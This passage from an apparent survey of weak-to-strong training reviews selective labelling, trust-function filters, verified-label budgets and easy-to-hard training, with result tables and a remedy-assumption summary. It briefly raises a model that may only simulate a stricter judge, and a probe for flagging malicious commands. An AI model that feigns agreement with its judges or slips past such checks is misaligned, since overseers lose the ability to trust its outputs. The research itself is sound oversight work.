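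*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* replaces the supervisor's label with the student's own answer when the student is likely to be right. The researchers had the student answer questions from a science dataset and trained a classifier to predict which ones the student would get right. On new tasks, if the classifier gave the student more than an 80% chance of being right, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise it trained on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

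| Supervisor and task | PGR, plain fine-tuning | PGR, confidence loss | PGR, selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, science | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-2, yes-or-no reading questions | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| GPT-2, everyday situations | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B, science | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B, yes-or-no reading questions | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B, everyday situations | 21% | 21% | 45% |

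Much of the gain came from the classifier. Without it, PGR in the last row fell to 21%. But the classifier also has to recognise what the student knows when the task is unfamiliar. After training on science questions, it separated known from unknown answers with an AUROC of 0.89 on another science dataset, but 0.48 on school mathematics, which is no better than chance. A classifier trained on mathematics reached 0.69.

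*Trust Functions* trains a small network to predict whether a supervisor's answer is right from the supervisor's internal activity at the end of that answer. The network learns from questions with known answers, then filters the supervisor's labels for a different dataset. In chess, where the training and target puzzles came from the same collection, the supervisor solved only 6.9% of puzzles, but about 95% of the labels the filter kept were correct.

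Students trained on filtered labels often did as well as students trained on an equal number of correct ones. The largest chess student did better, scoring 44.1% against 39.9%. Most of that gain came from the selection of puzzles, because the student still scored 43.6% when the researchers kept the same puzzles and replaced every label with the official answer. In another family of models, the largest chess student did worse with the filter, scoring 41.5% against 54.5% with correct labels. The filter also became less reliable when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

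This method can't carry over directly to human judges, since developers can't read a person's internal activity.

### Using a few verified labels

Developers may be able to verify a small number of labels at great expense. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) studies how to divide a budget between expensive, accurate labels and cheap, unreliable ones. If an accurate label costs ten times as much as an unreliable one, for example, the budget for 100 accurate labels could instead buy 1,000 unreliable ones, or 50 accurate and 500 unreliable.

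Verified labels can also show how far to trust the rest. *Trust Functions* uses a small checked sample to decide how strict its filter should be. If n of the checked labels pass the filter and a share r of those are wrong, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true error rate is no higher than

r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Developers would need to check 150 labels and find no errors to be 95% sure that fewer than about one label in ten is wrong. In the researchers' test, a 10% limit left 16.1% of the labels. The guarantee weakens if developers try many thresholds and choose the best. It covers only questions like those they checked, so it doesn't cover undetectable thefts.

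### Training only on questions the judge can answer

*Easy-to-hard training*, the original plan for the vault, leaves out every question the judge might get wrong. This removes any reward for copying the judge's mistakes, but the student still has to extend what it learns to harder questions.

In their chess test, Burns and colleagues found that training on easy puzzles often helped on puzzles with difficulty ratings up to 1,500 or more, but not on the hardest ones. On the language tasks, they kept the number of examples fixed and used only correct labels. Models trained only on easy questions were generally less accurate than those also trained on harder ones, though large models often still did well.

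*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports less encouraging results. Across six benchmarks and several model families and sizes, performance fell significantly as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions.

Easy questions can be useful even when they don't resemble the data developers care about. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers was larger, then used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. Methods that learned from unlabelled commands scored 0.75 or lower when at least 99% of those commands were safe, as they would be in practice. But with an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe reached only 0.67.

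The researchers also tested whether such methods could detect questions with no factual answer. The methods were about as confident when judging political opinions as when judging mathematics, so their confidence is a poor guide to where the training no longer applies.

Even perfect labels on easy questions can't separate the vault's two reporters.

### What each remedy assumes

| Remedy | Assumption about the judge's mistakes | Correct answers needed for training |
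|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | The student knows better and hasn't yet learned to copy them | None, but developers need the share of each answer |
| Bootstrapping | Each step removes more of them than it adds | None |
| Noisy channel | They follow a detectable pattern, and the strong model doesn't share them | None |
| Describing the judge | They vary between judges in ways that developers can describe | None, but the descriptions must be accurate |
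| Selective labels | The student's own answers are better wherever it seems to know | Some, from another dataset |
| Trust filter | The supervisor's internal activity gives them away | Some, from similar questions |
| Easy questions only | The judge makes none on the chosen questions | Enough to confirm this |

A remedy that trains without correct answers may still need them to check whether it worked. On the reading questions with GPT-2 as supervisor, the confidence loss made the student worse, and this showed only when the student's answers were compared with the correct ones.

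Developers can discard a training run if describing a stricter judge doesn't change the model's answers. But if the answers do change, the model may only be simulating a stricter person. Developers can also confirm that a judge is right about the easy questions, but not that the student model has correctly extended the judge's answers to the hard ones.

The remaining option is to test a remedy on questions with known answers and hope that it works as well on the others. That is uncertain, because the agents' best method recovered 97% of the gap on chatbot replies but 47% on code, and the researchers had the answers in both cases.
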